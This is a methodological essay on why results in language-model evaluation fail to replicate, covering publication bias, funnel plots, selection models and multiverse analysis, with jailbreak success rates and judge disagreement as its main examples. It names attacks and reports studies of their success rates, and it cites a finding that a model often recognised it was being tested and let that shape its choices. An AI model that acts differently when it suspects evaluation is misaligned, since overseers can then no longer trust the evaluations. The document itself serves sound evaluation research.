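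*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports both harmful and beneficial effects, on versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, but acknowledges that its design can't establish what caused them. One possible cause is an instruction given with the threat. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) attributes collapses in performance mainly to instructions that force the model to comply, and reports that removing those instructions restored performance even when the threat remained. Dobariya and Kumar told the models in every condition to reply with a single letter and not to explain, so their experiment can't show whether a threat would do the same damage when a model is free to reason in its answer. A replication that changed this instruction might find a different effect without casting doubt on the original results.

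### Studies that nobody can run again

For many studies of commercial models, even the closest kind of repeat is impossible. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers on language models from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to provide complete code and data. Only five of the 18 ran, and the researchers repeated those experiments up to 30 times each, within a budget of $500 per study. They partly reproduced two of the five and could not reproduce the other three.

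Most of the obstacles were missing materials or software problems. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, another 15 had gaps that could not be filled, and eight didn't name the model. Among the 18 more promising studies, six had missing files, six had problems with software versions and five had faulty code. Five relied on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn, the only obstacle specific to commercial models. A conference badge certifying reusable materials was little help, since about half of the papers with one no longer met its requirements a year later.

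Only some of the failed reproductions point to inflation. One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of programs from Python correctly, whereas the repeats gave a 95% range of 46% to 55%. In another, a method for summarising Java code scored higher in the repeats than in the paper. At least one of the partial successes is unconvincing because the repeats varied so much. The published precision of 75.2% for detecting security flaws lay within their range of 53% to 81%.

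These ranges cover variation between runs of the version that Angermeir and colleagues used. The Python paper didn't specify its version of GPT-4, so the gap could come from a different version, an error in the original or a difference in set-up. Five studies are too few to estimate a failure rate for other fields, and none is about jailbreaks or sycophancy. But researchers who attack commercial models rely on the same providers and also lose access when those providers withdraw models.

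### When both results are right

A later test can find a lower rate even if the first was accurate. The simplest reason is that the provider has replaced the model. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect this is why they found no benefit from step-by-step prompting, since newer models often reason step by step without being asked. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it, but their accuracy was almost identical. The original gain may have been real for models that answered immediately unless told to reason first.

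Publication can change the result of a repeat experiment. Once a jailbreak is public, the developer can train the model to refuse those prompts or block them with a filter. Researchers who reuse the same prompts will then get a low success rate, even though reworded prompts may still work. Test questions can also enter the training data of later models. A model that has memorized the answer to a word problem may no longer be misled by an irrelevant clause, although the same kind of clause would mislead it in a new problem.

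The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Test recognition could therefore explain a lower rate, but researchers who offer that explanation need to show that the model behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

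### What a convincing replication needs

Researchers can separate many of these explanations if the original team archived every response. They can apply a new judge to the old responses to measure how much of a difference comes from judging. Archived responses also remain available after a provider withdraws the model.

When model versions are fixed, researchers can tell whether a result changed because the model changed or because of a peculiarity of the items. A team can run the original items and a fresh set on both the old version and the current one. If the effect appears on the old version with both sets but on the current version with neither, the model has changed. If it appears on the old version only with the original items, the first study probably overgeneralised. If it appears on the current version only with the fresh items, the developer may have patched the model against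 the published prompts, or the model may have seen them in training. Open models are the safest choice because anyone can keep a copy. For commercial models, researchers should at least record the dated version and the day of the test.

The new items should match the originals in kind and difficulty, and the team shouldn't choose them by whether they show the effect.

The team should also state in advance the smallest effect that would matter, and use enough items to find it. When every item appears in both conditions, the number needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

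n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where δ is the smallest effect of interest and d is the share of items whose outcome differs between the conditions. If 10% of outcomes differ, finding a 4-point effect takes about 490 items, and finding a 2-point effect takes about 1,960. With 50 items, the effect would have to be about 12.5 points.

A null result counts against the original claim only if its uncertainty interval excludes the smallest effect of interest. If that effect is 4 points, Cai and colleagues' combined results for rude prompts meet this standard. In Vaugrante and colleagues' study, even a difference of exactly zero on a single model would not rule out a 4-point gain.

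## Are weak results missing from the literature, and can a funnel plot show it?

A null result can correct an inflated claim only if somebody publishes it. This field has no regulator's files like those on antidepressant trials, so the evidence on missing results is indirect. It includes arguments about what people have reason to publish, counts of existing papers, and statistical tests for gaps in the published results.

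The effect of missing results depends on what the teams were testing. Suppose 20 teams each invent a jailbreak. Five of the jailbreaks succeed on 60% of requests and the other 15 on 5%, and only the best five are published. Each published rate may be accurate, but the average success rate across all 20 jailbreaks is about 19%. This gap matters little to a developer, who has to withstand the best attacks. Suppose instead that all 20 teams test the same jailbreak on small test sets, and only those with the highest rates publish. The published rate for that jailbreak is then too high because of the winner's curse.

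### Incentives and evidence

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) write in *Reproducibility* that AI researchers rarely publish negative results because reviewers reject them, they take time to write up, and they get few citations. These are good reasons to expect publication bias, but they don't show how large it is.

Counts of positive results come closer to showing whether weak results are missing. Lee cites a study by Fanelli of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research on machine learning for fluid flow and found a lack of negative results, from which they concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse than the baseline. But they also found weak baselines, which may also explain the lack. If the baseline is weak enough, nearly every experiment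 will show an improvement, and there will be few negative results to hide. A lenient judge could have the same effect on jailbreak research, so a literature full of high success rates isn't enough to show that low ones are missing.

### Counting attack and defence papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the attack and defence papers that survey articles cite. Sixteen surveys from leading security venues cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang did the same for another 21 surveys, on subjects from deepfakes to language models. In the 15 for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, the ratio averaged 2.15 and ranged from 0.3 to 5.1.

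Averaging the surveys' ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites four attack papers for every defence paper and another does the reverse, the average ratio is 2.1, although the two kinds of paper may be equally common overall. Multiplying Zhang's average counts by the number of surveys gives about 878 attack papers and 557 defence papers, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio also depends on the survey's topic. A survey of black-box attacks cited 34 times as many attack papers as defence papers, while surveys of defensive methods, including one on guardrails against jailbreaks, cited more defence papers than attack papers.

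Even a perfect count of papers would show only what people write. To show that authors suppress weak results, a researcher would have to know how many experiments people started and how the unpublished ones turned out. If more people choose to work on attacks, there will be more attack papers even if everyone publishes everything. The two kinds of paper could also be equally common even if authors discard every weak result.

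Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about 2.1 to 1 at security venues but only 1.1 to 1 at AI venues, and the conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. This difference is also ambiguous, because reviewers at security venues may prefer attacks, or authors may send their attack papers there.

Zhang's explanation for the imbalance is relevant to inflation. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks on many models without making the model less useful. An attack paper therefore only has to show that the attack can work. If its success rate comes from those favourable conditions, readers may still take it as an estimate of how often the attack works in general.

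### Who gains from a low rate?

Researchers who propose defences publish attack success rates, as those who propose attacks do. They want the attack to work well without their defence and badly with it. They can get a low rate by testing only existing attacks, which weren't designed to get around the new defence. Zhang cites a survey by Suya and colleagues that lists this among the field's recurring problems.

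Researchers who propose a new attack also benefit when older attacks score badly in their comparison, so they have little reason to tune an older attack's settings or look for bugs in its code.

A company that sells a model also benefits from low published rates. It can run many internal tests and choose which to describe. It may also keep its defences secret, and Zhang argues that the public literature can therefore seem to contain many attacks and few defences even where defences are in use.

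The direction of the bias therefore depends on who reports the rate. A collection that combines attack papers, defence papers and company reports could contain strong biases in opposite directions, and its average might look reasonable only because those biases cancel out.

### How the statistical tools work

A funnel plot has one point for each study. The horizontal axis shows the study's effect and the vertical axis shows its standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. If all the studies estimate the same effect and every one is published, the points form an upside-down funnel, because small studies scatter widely and large ones stay close to the true value. If weak results from small studies are missing, one bottom corner of the funnel is empty.

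*Egger's test* checks for this lopsidedness by fitting a line through the points, giving precise studies more weight:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

A slope b₁ of zero means that small and large studies find similar effects on average. The intercept b₀ is the predicted effect for a study with no random error, and some researchers use it as a corrected estimate. A rank correlation between effects and standard errors is a simpler test of the same pattern.

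In the distraction example with a true effect of 5 points, the significant results alone averaged 17.2 points with 100 items per condition, 9.2 with 400 and 5.6 with 1,570. Egger's line slopes steeply through these three averages, as expected, but its intercept, which serves as the corrected estimate, is too low at 1.7 points. Replacing the standard error with its square raises the intercept to 5.0, the true effect. PET-PEESE combines the two versions and usually relies on the second only when the first indicates an effect.

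*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) applied the PET-PEESE correction to published language models to check whether certain design features look more beneficial than they are. The corrected benefits were small, though each was estimated from only about six tasks. The paper also notes that no correction can account for designs that somebody tried but never reported.

*Trim-and-fill* removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, then estimates the centre from the studies that remain. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side, and recalculates the average. The method assumes that the missing studies are those with the most extreme results in one direction.

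These tools all assume that a study's size is unrelated to the true effect it measures. If researchers use small samples where they expect large effects, the funnel will be asymmetric even if no studies are missing. Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for reviews of medical evidence, warns against equating asymmetry with publication bias. *Investigating and dealing with publication and other biases in meta-analysis* advises against "correcting" estimates at all, because the result may depend heavily on the assumptions.

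*Selection models* instead test for missing non-significant results. The simplest assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution and that a non-significant result is w times as likely to be published as a significant one. It then finds the average effect, spread and w that best fit the published results. Suppose researchers run 100 studies with an average power of 50%, and half of the 50 non-significant results go unpublished. That leaves 50 significant and 25 non-significant results in the literature, and a good model should estimate w at about 0.5.

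Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, tested six methods in simulations with 5,184 combinations of conditions. When the data met its assumptions, the simple selection model detected bias 77% of the time with 100 studies. When publication depended gradually on a study's power, without a sharp cut-off at significance, the detection rate fell to 37%. When, in addition, a fifth of the significant results were false positives, the rate was 21% even with 1,000 studies.

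The selection model can also adjust the estimate in the wrong direction. In one of Schimmack's examples, the true average effect was zero, and publication bias had raised the estimate to 0.13. The fitted selection model treated non-significant results as *more* likely to be published, which raised the estimate further, to 0.17. Schimmack recommends z-curve, a method he helped develop, which uses the spread of the significant results to estimate how many non-significant ones there should be. Its confidence intervals reflected the uncertainty better, but it also had low power in most conditions.

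### The tools in use

A funnel plot of security user studies has already turned out lopsided. In *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, Groß (2020) started from 146 studies of how people deal with security, published between 2006 and 2016. He could extract usable results from only about a third of them, and plotted 431 statistical tests from 47 papers. The rank correlation between a paper's average effect and its average standard error was 0.349 (p < 0.001), so smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Groß concluded that small studies without significant findings had gone unpublished.

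The papers had little in common except that they studied users and security, and Groß stresses that his work isn't a proper meta-analysis. Researchers may have used small samples where they expected strong effects. Groß considers this unlikely because the field has few reliable estimates to base such expectations on. However, a pilot study or a good guess would be enough.

The choice of effect measure may also have contributed to the pattern. Most of the tests compared two averages, and the standard error of a standardised difference grows with the difference. *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* shows that this can make publication bias look more common and more severe than it is. With 20 people per group, the standard error rises only from 0.32 for no difference to 0.33 for a large difference of 0.8, so I expect the distortion to explain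 at most a small part of the pattern.

Groß similarly found that tests with lower statistical power tended to have larger effects (rank correlation −0.338), which he took as evidence of the winner's curse. But he used absolute effects, which ignore direction, and chance makes these larger in small studies even when every result is published.

The closest precedent for a success rate comes from privacy research. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) collected 14 attempts to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Eleven were reported in enough detail to calculate a success rate. The pooled rate was 26%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 48%.

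El Emam and colleagues then asked how many unpublished failures would change that conclusion. If 23 more attacks had each identified 10% of the records, the whole interval would have fallen below 26%. That number is realistic by a common rule of thumb, which treats up to 5k + 10 unpublished studies as plausible, where k is the number of published ones. For 11 published studies, the limit is 65. They also considered the opposite bias, in which successful attacks go unreported because someone who identifies many people for a questionable purpose has good reason to keep quiet.

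The review's funnel plot was hard to interpret. Success rates varied widely on small databases and were mostly tiny on large ones. This could be because failures on small databases went unpublished, but large databases may also be better protected, and some attackers wanted to identify only one person. A journalist, for example, identified one person among 657,000 users of a search engine. This showed only that identification was possible, but the review's table records it as 1 of 657,000, a very low success rate with a very small standard error.

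The same calculation is easy to adapt to jailbreaks. If ten published attacks have an average success rate of 70%, five unpublished attacks that each succeed 10% of the time would lower the average to 50%. Only a few unpublished attacks would be needed to lower the average this much, though the calculation isn't evidence that they exist.

The tools can also give conflicting results. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies and found almost no difference on average (0.02 standard deviations). Egger's test found significant asymmetry (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no missing studies, and Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low.

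That conclusion is too confident for 12 comparisons. Three of them had between 3,900 and 4,511 participants and came from just two studies, while the other nine had between 300 and 1,008. Egger's test was therefore largely comparing two studies with the other five, which used different models, topics and formats. Any of those differences could produce a slope. With so few studies, trim-and-fill is also unlikely to detect a missing one.

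*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) reports the same disagreement between methods. Egger's test was significant for two of its three outcomes, but trim-and-fill added no studies for any of them. For one of the two, the paper reports that 4,583 unpublished studies would be needed to overturn the result. The usual calculation of this "fail-safe" number assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average, but some may have found a negative one, so fewer might be enough.

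*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) describes another meta-analysis of AI in education, in which Wang and Fan reported in 2025 that ChatGPT had substantial benefits for learning. Six days later, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues published a reanalysis that indicated substantial publication bias. The journal retracted the original in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis.

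### A lopsided funnel with no study missing

Nobody appears to have published a funnel plot or a pooled analysis of jailbreak or sycophancy rates, and probably nobody has for distraction effects either. The standard tools would fail for attack success rates (ASRs) because the standard error of a rate depends on the rate itself, so effect and precision are linked even when no results have been suppressed.

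The direction of the link depends on the scale. In percentage points, a rate near 100% has a small standard error. Meta-analysts often convert rates to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because these have no upper or lower limit. If r of n requests succeed, the standard error in log-odds is

SE = √(1/r + 1/(n − r))

This becomes large when either successes or failures are rare. The table shows six invented attacks, each tested on 100 requests. Suppose that every measured rate equals the true one, which leaves out chance, and that no other attacks exist.

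| ASR | Standard error in points | Log-odds | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 4.9 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 2.94 | 0.46 |

The 95% rate looks more than twice as precise as the 50% rate when measured in percentage points, but less than half as precise in log-odds. The rank correlation between effect and standard error is −1 in percentage points and +1 in log-odds, although all six studies are the same size.

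Egger's test shows significant asymmetry on both scales, but in opposite directions (p ≈ 0.003 and p ≈ 0.008). In log-odds, the less precise studies have higher rates, which is the classic sign of publication bias, and the regression intercept corresponds to a "corrected" ASR of 12%, although the true average is 74%. In percentage points, the intercept is 125%, which is impossible.

Published jailbreak rates are often in the range where this problem is worst. A January 2026 survey, *Jailbreaking LLMs*, gives typical rates of 90% to 99% for advanced automated attacks on open models, and 80% to 94% for attacks on commercial ones. With 100 requests, an increase in the success rate from 90% to 99% lowers the standard error from 3.0 to 1.0 percentage points but raises it from 0.33 to 1.0 in log-odds. An attack that succeeds every time has infinite log-odds, so researchers can't plot it on that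 scale without an arbitrary adjustment.

Real data show the same sensitivity to scale. *Meta-analysis of AI posture recognition for work-related musculoskeletal disorders prevention* reports Egger's tests for five performance measures, each on three scales, and 12 of the 15 tests were significant. The funnel plot for accuracy was asymmetric in raw proportions and in log-odds, but not after the Freeman–Tukey transformation, which makes the standard error depend almost entirely on the sample size.

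Medical statisticians Barker and colleagues (2021), in *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews*, also recommend against funnel plots and Egger's test for proportions, partly because a proportion has no obvious "positive" result that journals would prefer. This objection is weaker for jailbreaks, since the inventors of an attack clearly prefer a high success rate. But it applies again if the plot also includes defence papers, whose authors want a low rate.

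Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues also found that funnel plots are inaccurate for proportions. *Magnitude of standard precautions practices among healthcare workers in health facilities* describes their alternative as plotting log-odds against study size. This removes the false link between a rate and its precision, because study size, here the number of requests, doesn't depend on how many requests succeed.

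### Shared test sets and missing p-values

Plotting effect size against sample size works only if sample sizes vary for reasons unrelated to the attack. Jailbreak researchers mostly use the same few test sets or subsets of them. If every study used 100 requests, all the points would lie on a horizontal line, and readers couldn't use the plot to compare small studies with large ones.

When sample sizes differ, the requests usually differ too. In the poetry study, for example, the results for 20 hand-written poems differed from those for 1,200 converted prompts. On a funnel plot, this gap would look like a typical small-study effect, although both results are in the same paper and the two sets contained different kinds of prompts.

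Studies that share requests are also less independent. If a popular test set contains many harmless requests, every paper that uses it will report high rates. Twenty such papers would cluster tightly, and their shared error would look like agreement.

Results also vary with the judge and the attempt budget, for reasons unrelated to publication. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. On one attack, two of their judges differed by more than 90 points, which is far larger than any plausible effect of missing studies. A funnel plot that combines such results would mostly show differences in the estimands chosen.

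Selection models have a different problem, because they need a threshold that affects publication. Few evaluation papers report statistics, and even if they did, a jailbreak's p-value would seldom be informative. An attack that raises compliance only from 5% to 25% on 100 requests is already clearly statistically significant. If it goes unpublished, that is probably because an older attack reaches 50%. The success rate a new attack has to beat changes as more attacks are published, and the standard models don't include it.

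These tools are better suited to studies of sycophancy and distraction. The effects in those studies are usually differences from a baseline, some are close to zero, and a null result is possible. But the studies would still need comparable controls, and few groups of studies measure the same thing.

### A design that could work

A useful analysis would start with a fixed search and a narrow question, such as how often one well-known attack succeeds against one open model with a single response per request. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compiles 246 jailbreak papers and 12 jailbreak benchmarks, published between November 2022 and November 2024, that could serve as a starting list. Most come from four curated collections of prominent work, so a researcher would also need to search a database for obscure papers, where weak results are more likely to appear. Strohmaier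 and colleagues repeat their search every two months and publish a new version each time, which would also suit a field that changes as quickly as this one.

The researcher should extract every relevant rate from each paper, including those in appendices and comparison tables, because authors who need one strong finding to get published may still report their weak ones there. In *The significance gap*, Žanko and Culina found that 98.9% of 358 ecology studies contained at least one significant result, but only 49.7% of the individual results were significant. In the main text, 60.1% of results were significant, compared with 48.5% in supplements.

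Comparison tables are especially valuable because they contain the same attack as reported by people with different interests. Its inventors want a high rate, later rivals want a low one, and the authors of a neutral benchmark may not care. A multilevel model could compare them while allowing for results from the same paper or test set to resemble each other:

log-odds of success = a + b/n + c × inventor + u(paper) + v(test set)

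Here n is the number of requests, and "inventor" is 1 when a team reports its own attack and 0 otherwise. The terms u and v are random intercepts, like the adjustment for each question in the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic. The model should use the counts of successes and failures directly, which avoids the misleading standard errors. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis in psychology, used 1/n in a version of Egger's test for the same reason. A positive b would mean smaller test sets give higher rates.

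A positive c would mean that inventors report higher rates than others do. If the inventors find 60% and everyone else 45%, c is about 0.6. The inventors may have inflated their result, or their rivals may have run the attack badly. The researcher could tell which by running the code under both groups' settings and applying one judge to all the responses. This wouldn't be possible for every paper. In Chu, Shen and colleagues' sample, which also covers prompt injection and hallucination, only 44% of the papers that didn't introduce a benchmark had a public code repository.

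Comparing conference papers with preprints could also help show whether weak results are missing. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of research on AI efficiency, couldn't use funnel plots because it had recorded only whether each paper reported an improvement. Instead, it compared how often conference papers and preprints reported one, adjusting for the year and the scale of the system. If conference papers report higher jailbreak rates than similar preprints, reviewers may be favouring strong results. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out missing results, because authors may have discarded weak ones before writing a preprint.

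The sample would probably be too small to show whether weak results are missing. In Schimmack's simulations with gradual selection, where a fifth of significant results were false, the two best methods detected bias only 10% and 20% of the time with 300 studies. A narrow question about one attack and one model might yield a few dozen. The researcher should therefore report intervals for b and c, since wide intervals would show that substantial bias remains possible even when neither estimate is significant. No analysis of published papers can recover an experiment that nobody wrote up, and registered reports are meant to prevent that loss.

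## What happens when every defensible analysis is run?

Registered reports keep whole experiments from going unpublished. A published paper can still leave out results when researchers could have analysed their data in many reasonable ways but report only one. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers run all the reasonable versions and report how much the results vary.

### One dataset, 120 analyses

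Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency*. Researchers list every decision between the raw data and the result, along with the options they can justify for each. They then form all the combinations, discard any whose choices contradict each other, run the same analysis on the rest and show the full range of results.

Steegen et al. applied this to a 2013 study by Durante and colleagues, which had found in a sample of 275 women that religiosity depended on a combination of fertility and relationship status (p = 0.012). Durante and colleagues had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next cycle, who counts as single, and which women to exclude under each of two criteria. Steegen et al. took alternative options from the same team's other papers where they could. There were 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations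 of options, of which 60 were inconsistent. Only seven of the remaining 120 gave a significant result, and about six would do so on average if there were no effect.

The second study, with 502 women, gave a less clear result, with 88 of 210 combinations significant. Much of the variation came from one answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. Rewording it would have cut the 120 combinations in the first study to 40. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse, and they prefer better measurement to a long list of results that disagree.

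Some findings hold up much better. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study of how much news outlets in different countries write about China. All 144 combinations of analysis choices gave an effect in the original direction, although some intervals included zero. By contrast, *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) reanalysed a code-review study that Cassee had co-written. Nine decisions produced 3,072 combinations, and only six of them reproduced the published results.

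### How choices multiply in a jailbreak study

A researcher who tests one attack on one model might face the following choices.

| Choice | Reasonable options |
|---|---|
| Test set | Three common sets of 100 requests |
| System prompt | None, or the developer's default |
| Temperature | 0.7 or 1.0 |
| Responses per request | 1, 10 or 100 |
| Judge | Keyword rule, classifier, or language model with a rubric |
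| Baseline | None, one plain request, or as many plain requests as attack attempts |

These options give 324 combinations. When the attack gets only one response, the last two baselines are the same, so 36 combinations are duplicates and 288 remain.

The researcher can calculate all 288 results from 12 sets of responses, because only the first three choices require separate sets, and they have 12 combinations. Collecting 100 attacked and 100 plain responses to each request would take 240,000 responses in total. Beyer and colleagues judged more than 20 times as many when they compared two judges. Attacks that refine their prompts over many rounds would take more computation, because a larger budget may change the search itself. When a full multiverse is impractical, Linde and colleagues suggest running only the most important combinations or a random sample. They also advise reporting the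 combinations that fail to run, which papers usually leave out.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran part of such a grid in October 2026. They tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 AdvBench requests. Their three judges were a keyword rule, the classifier from Huang and colleagues' 2023 study, and a Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT criteria. The table shows success rates for five of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

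| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception, a fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first with the keyword rule and the classifier but last with the StrongREJECT criteria. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which the keyword rule counts as a success. Across all eight attacks, the keyword and StrongREJECT rankings have a correlation of −0.46, so an attack that ranks high with one tends to rank low with the other.

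The classifier counted no DeepInception responses as successes on any model, but it counted most of the translation responses, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient than the StrongREJECT judge.

The disagreement may come partly from which responses each judge saw. The translation attack produced four responses per request. The keyword rule counted a success if any of the four lacked a refusal phrase, a separate scoring model picked one for the classifier, and the StrongREJECT judge used the highest score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some details of this selection remain unspecified. DeepInception produced only one response per request, so selection can't explain why its average ranges from 0% to 66%.

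They also didn't repeat the full experiment, and they don't claim that any difference is statistically significant. A gap of 93 points is very unlikely to come from chance in which requests were chosen, but many of the smaller differences between attacks easily could.

Other choices barely affected the results. For every attack and model, the average StrongREJECT score was within about 5 points of the share of requests that scored above 0.5, so it matters little whether the study reported averages or success rates.

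### Subtracting the rate for plain requests

Nguyen and colleagues also sent each model the 50 requests without any attack. The next table shows the results for Vicuna with one more choice added, whether to subtract the success rate of these plain requests. Each cell gives the success rate with the attack, followed by the difference in brackets.

| Vicuna 7B | Keyword rule | Classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
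|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Translation | 100% (+70) | 80% (+76) | 6% (−18) |
| Persuasion | 92% (+62) | 18% (+14) | 100% (+76) |
| PAIR | 96% (+66) | 44% (+40) | 34% (+10) |
| GCG | 90% (+60) | 36% (+32) | 34% (+10) |
| Average of all eight attacks | 86.8% (+56.8) | 27.5% (+23.5) | 47.3% (+23.3) |

By the StrongREJECT criteria, Vicuna was less likely to give a useful answer to a translated request than to a plain one. The 10-point gains for PAIR and GCG could be due to chance, since each amounts to five requests and has a standard error of about 9 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent.

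After the subtraction, the classifier and the StrongREJECT judge give almost the same average effect, 23.5 and 23.3 points, but their estimates differ by 94 points for translation and 62 for persuasion. Two judges can therefore produce similar averages even when at least one of them is badly wrong about individual attacks.

The baseline is also less fair than it could be, because the persuasion attack had five responses per request and the plain request only one. If every plain request had a 24% chance of success on each attempt, 75% would succeed at least once in five attempts, and the attack's effect would shrink from 76 points to 25. Some requests are harder than others, so the true five-attempt baseline is probably between 24% and 75%. Another weakness of the persuasion result, which Nguyen and colleagues disclose, is that the same Qwen3 model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the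 answers.

### Choices that interact

Researchers often check robustness by changing one choice at a time, but this can miss effects that appear only when choices are combined. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of repeated plain requests on Llama 2, the success rate after one response was 0% under all three judges. After 100 responses, it ranged from 50% under the StrongREJECT criteria to 100% under the keyword rule. A researcher who compared the judges using only single responses would have concluded that the choice of judge made no difference.

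The attempt budget can also reverse a ranking. In the main experiment on Vicuna, the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64% of requests by the StrongREJECT criteria. DeepInception, with a single response, succeeded on 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack five responses, which left rewriting with a single search. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. This changed both the number of searches and the number of responses for rewriting, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Either set-up would look reasonable if a paper reported only that one.

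### Do researchers choose the favourable option?

Even when defensible analyses give a wide range of results, researchers may not be picking the flattering ones. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text, and developers can choose the instruction for each test. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small open models on 11 tasks, with about 40 plausible instructions per task. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median score across those instructions.

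The BGE models were exceptions. Their published scores were unusually low on three tasks, so their developers had evidently not searched for the best instruction for those tasks. The bge-large model rose from fifth place to third when its score with its best instructions was compared with its rivals' published scores.

Researchers who propose a new attack have the same incentive to report the best version, so a similar tendency is likely in jailbreak research, though the size of the effect may differ. A score above the median isn't always inflated. If developers trained a model to expect a certain instruction, its score with that instruction fairly measures how it performs when used as intended. An attack's success rate with its recommended settings can also be fair if the researchers chose those settings using requests other than the ones they tested it on.

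In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied a practice closer to automated judging. Social scientists now often have language models label texts, for example by political position, and then run statistics on the labels. Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, intended or not. In *p-hacking*, researchers try different analyses until one is significant, whereas the choices in LLM hacking change the data themselves.

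One study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the most capable models and 50% with the smallest. Deliberate manipulation was easy, because for 94.4% of hypotheses with no true effect, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a significant effect.

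The general warning applies directly to jailbreak judges, since they also label text, but the percentages don't. Baumann and colleagues mostly counted changes in statistical significance, and the error rate approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05. Large jailbreak effects are far from that threshold. The models also missed real effects more often than they produced false ones, so the 31% figure is not a rate of inflation. The results are more relevant to small differences in sycophancy, where a few changed labels can create or remove an effect.

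The wording of the judge's prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, while the kind of task explained 21%. Using 100 human labels worked better for avoiding false positives than using 100,000 labels from a model.

### Invalid options can hide a real effect

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that it can mix bad measurements with good ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out how quickly the bad ones outnumber the good. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better every time, only one of the 32 makes all the right choices. With three options per decision, only one in 243 does.

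One demonstration used simulated data on 300 people, in which each standard deviation of inflammation raised depression by 0.20 standard deviations. Running every combination of the available measures, adjustments and outlier rules gave 1,216 analyses with a median effect of 0.01. Some estimates were significantly positive and others significantly negative. A reader would probably conclude that the effect was fragile or absent, although it was real. Many of the analyses used a poor measure of inflammation or adjusted for fatigue, which biased the estimate because depression partly caused fatigue in the simulation.

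They propose justifying the options before combining them. When the evidence suggests that two options are about equally good, both belong in the multiverse. When one is clearly better, researchers should leave out the other. When the options probably differ but nobody knows which is better, researchers should analyse them separately. Applying these rules to the simulation reduced its 1,216 analyses to 12, in two sets of six that made different assumptions about fatigue.

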